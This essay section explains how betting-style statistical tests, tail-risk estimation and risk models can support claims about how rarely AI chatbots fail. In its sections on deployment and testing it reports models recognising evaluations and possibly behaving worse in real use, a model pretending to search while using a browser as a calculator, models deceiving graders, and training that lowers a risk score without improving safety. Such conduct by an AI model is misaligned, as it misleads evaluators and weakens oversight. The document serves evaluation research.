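Passing a test supports a claim about how often a system fails, for example that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions in fewer than 1% of test conversations. Turning that claim into a probability of catastrophe takes several more steps. The failure rate must be low enough given how many people will use the system, the system must behave in use as it did in the test, and someone must estimate how often a failure leads to disaster. Bets can check some of these steps much better than others.

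### Failures too rare to see

Even a test with three million trials and no failures, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, may be too lenient. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. A product that answers a billion queries a day could pass this test and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. To rule out an average of one failure a year, an evaluator would need about three years of traffic without a failure.

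Evaluators can run fewer trials if they make failures more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations, then sample answers from that version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce about the same estimates.

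Skeptic can bet on the unsafe version too. If it is at least 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each harmful answer, a failure rate of one in a million in the original means a rate of at least one in a thousand in the unsafe version. About 3,000 harmless answers in a row from the unsafe version would rule that out. But the evaluator can compare the two versions only on answers that appear, so a kind of harm that the alteration doesn't encourage could stay hidden. The bet would then be unfair without anyone noticing.

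### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer has appeared. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

Their method converts each query's failure probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴.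 The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase.

| Queries | Failure probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Extrapolation |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Extrapolation |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one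 specific harmful answer, which is lower than the probability of any harmful answer. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, much smaller than the step from a test set to billions of queries.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes two ways the extrapolation can fail. The line may bend beyond the tested range, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the queries. A test set of 44 queries has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. On toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the method underestimated the highest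 probability of a reply starting with an offensive word for all eleven models tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, and suggest checking the model with measurements not used in training.

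No equivalent of Ville's inequality limits how wrong an extrapolation can be, so only its track record can make it credible. Skeptic can bet against an extrapolation if the developer states a probability, such as a 90% chance that the worst of the first million queries will fail less than a fifth of the time. Skeptic can't bet against a single best guess like those in the table, because it comes without odds. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

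Estimates of exactly zero cause a different problem, because Skeptic's winnings are unlimited if the event happens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that stays finite in that case and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Such scores are convenient for comparing methods, but they no longer translate directly into Skeptic's capital.

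### When real use differs from the test

A betting test's error guarantee covers only the inputs the evaluator sampled. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in a million ordinary prompts and on one in 100 prompts that use a certain trick. If the trick appears in one in 100,000 test prompts, the overall failure rate is 1.1 in a million. If the trick then spreads online and appears in one in 1,000 real prompts, the rate rises tenfold, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

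Small changes in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates also vary substantially with the mix of prompts.

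Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI uses these rates to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. The median forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

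For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed count, which is equivalent to a betting game. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, that means about 246 cases instead of 12. A Skeptic who bet on twice the forecast rate would have doubled their capital 246 times, while the other replies would have divided it by about 150,000. The final capital would have been a 69-digit multiple of the starting capital.

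This calculation treats the replies as independent, but no plausible correction for dependence would make the forecast credible. Betting can therefore expose a bad forecast of common misbehaviour within weeks of release. Overall, the forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

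Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how its tools worked, rather than from changes in what users wrote. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But these releases followed one another within months and served similar users, and a model with very different abilities could attract very different requests. OpenAI also says the method, as tested, can't measure misbehaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

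### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts. Shown one of each, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

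These experiments measure what a model can recognise when asked, which doesn't show that it notices unprompted or acts differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing thoughts about being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made harmful actions more likely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on open models' answers.

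If a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, its failure rate can be much higher in use than in tests. For example, a model might recognise 99% of tests, mistake 5% of real conversations for tests, and misbehave in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real. It would then fail in one in 10,000 tests and almost one in 100 real conversations, a rate 95 times as high. A betting test could correctly certify the lower rate. After release, a Skeptic who bet that the real rate was 95 times the certified one would usually have a capital above 20 at the first failure, after about 100 conversations. That is fast enough to catch minor failures, but too late if the first failure is a disaster.

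### When the grader is wrong more often than the model

Evaluators usually need another AI system to grade millions of answers. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and its grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers. In ten million answers, the grader flags nine of the ten failures and about 1,000 safe answers. Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, and the measured failure rate is about 100 times the true one. Skeptic could never use these grades to show that the rate is below one in a million.

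People can fix this by reviewing the 1,009 flagged answers. Missed failures are harder to fix, because nobody can review ten million unflagged answers. If the grader misses half of all failures, three million answers without a flag rule out only failure rates of two in a million or higher. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, unflagged answers give no evidence about how often that kind occurs, no matter how many there are.

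An evaluator can test the grader by mixing known failures among the other answers. If the grader catches 59 in a row, Skeptic can reject the claim that the grader misses at least 5% of such failures. The test covers only the kinds of failure the evaluator included, and a model that deceives its users may also deceive the grader. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI graders are fallible but don't give an error rate. Williams and colleagues rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some deceptive behaviour, and warn that future models may reason less openly.

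People must also agree on what counts as a failure. A grader that flags any discussion of explosives and one that flags only usable instructions will produce different failure rates for the same model, and neither rate is the probability that somebody gets hurt.

### From a failure to a disaster

Risk models connect failures to harm by breaking a disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each step, given the ones before it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. In one approach it reviews, analysts describe a scenario such as a cyberattack, use past data to estimate the risk without AI, and ask experts how much an AI system's test results should change the estimate for each step. A simulation then combines the estimates and their uncertainties.

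Suppose criminals send a chatbot 100,000 requests a year for help with attacking power grids. Experts estimate that one request in 1,000 gets useful help, one in 100 attackers who get help breaks into a grid, and one break-in in 1,000 causes a mass-casualty disaster. By these estimates, 100 attackers get useful help each year, one of them breaks into a grid, and the expected number of disasters is 0.001, so the yearly risk is about 0.1%. The last column shows, for each step, how long Skeptic would typically need to reach a capital of 20 if the true probability of that step were double the estimate and the other estimates were right.

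| Step | Estimate | Expected number a year | Time to expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request gets useful help | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 4 weeks |
| The attacker breaks in | 1 in 100 | 1 | 8 years |
| The break-in causes a disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 7,700 years |

The developer can check the estimate for requests against its own logs. To check the estimate for break-ins, Jackson and colleagues suggest randomised trials of particular risk scenarios. Developers already run studies that measure how much a model helps novice hackers with a set challenge. A trial that gave about 765 participants access to the chatbot would replace the eight years of waiting, though volunteers attacking a practice target may not behave like criminals attacking a real one.

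The estimate for disasters rests on judgment alone. Skeptic would typically need about 15 disasters to show that the estimate was half the true probability. A larger error would show up sooner, but still only after a disaster. If the true probability were one in ten instead of one in 1,000, the yearly risk would be about 10% instead of 0.1%, and even perfect data on chatbot requests wouldn't show the difference. Blackouts and other lesser accidents can serve as cruxes that change the estimate, but forecasters still have to judge how much evidence a blackout provides about mass casualties.

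Multiplying the estimates also assumes that errors in one step are unrelated to errors in the others. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose all three estimates are right on average, but there is a 50% chance that AI helps attackers so much that each probability is 1.8 times its estimate, and a 50% chance that each is only 0.2 times its estimate. The average risk is then (1.8³ + 0.2³)/2 ≈ 2.9 times the product of the estimates. Modelling such connections takes a lot of work, because ten quantities form 45 pairs.

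A model of one scenario also leaves out the risk from every other scenario. Workshop participants said that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but it can't show that the total risk is below a legal limit.

Because data are lacking, Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and treating agreement among them as a reason for confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources share errors, as with the 241 language models that answered the extinction survey. This is a particular concern if analysts replace scarce human experts with language models, as some groups are already trying to do. The workshop report calls this practice circular because the systems that supply the estimates have the same design as the ones being assessed.

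### What to write down before the test

Bets can hold a developer accountable only if the terms are recorded before the results arrive. For a chatbot release, the developer and the regulator might agree on the following terms.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | This version gives usable attack instructions in at least 1 in 100,000 real conversations during its first month |
| Measurement | The definition of usable instructions, the grader's version and the rules for human review |
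| Stakes | A starting capital of 1, a betting rule, and rejection at a capital of 20 |
| Data access | A random sample of conversations, which nobody inspects until the terms are final |
| Skeptic | The person or organisation that places the bets, and its ties to the developer |
| Consequence | What happens if Skeptic reaches 20, and what happens if Skeptic doesn't |

The choice of null hypothesis determines who suffers when data are scarce. A short test leaves the chatbot uncleared if the null hypothesis is that it is dangerous, but leaves it on the market if the null hypothesis is that it is safe.

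The choice of which claim to test also affects who can play Skeptic. A developer can safely bet against the claim that its own product is dangerous, because no betting rule can raise the chance of wrongly clearing the product above 5%, as long as the data are genuine and the developer reports every attempt. But a developer betting against the claim that its product is safe could bet badly on purpose, so that test requires a Skeptic who wants to win.

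Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that the institutions that test influential forecasts of AI progress have no ties to the companies involved. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should audit a developer it has previously provided services to. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them.

Outsiders need to see the data to challenge a forecast effectively. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with 100,000 public ones from WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Workshop participants proposed giving different bodies different levels of access, so that only trusted technical experts see attack details. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report dangers in good faith, and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

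OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study shows why advance records are useful even when researchers act in good faith. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The revised forecasts beat those from OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, with a p-value of 0.6%. The researchers then found a mistake that had made the existing tests look worse, and correcting it raised the p-value to 4.7%. They also found that someone had typed 74 instead of 267.7 for the previous rate of one kind of misbehaviour, which had made their method look better. Because they had registered both sets of forecasts and disclosed the corrections, readers can see how much the conclusion depended on each change.

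Current rules require much less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term and experts disagree on what it means. In their account, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies' frameworks name abilities that would trigger extra safeguards, but often in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which are too vague for Skeptic to bet against.

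As Jackson and colleagues describe them, these rules don't appear to require a null hypothesis, a betting rule or an independent Skeptic. Regulators could start by making developers state, for every probability in a risk model, what observation within a year would count against it. For the chatbot, the developer would give a number of cases in the logs for requests, and could give the result of a trial for break-ins. The developer might have to say that only a disaster would count against the probability that a break-in causes one.
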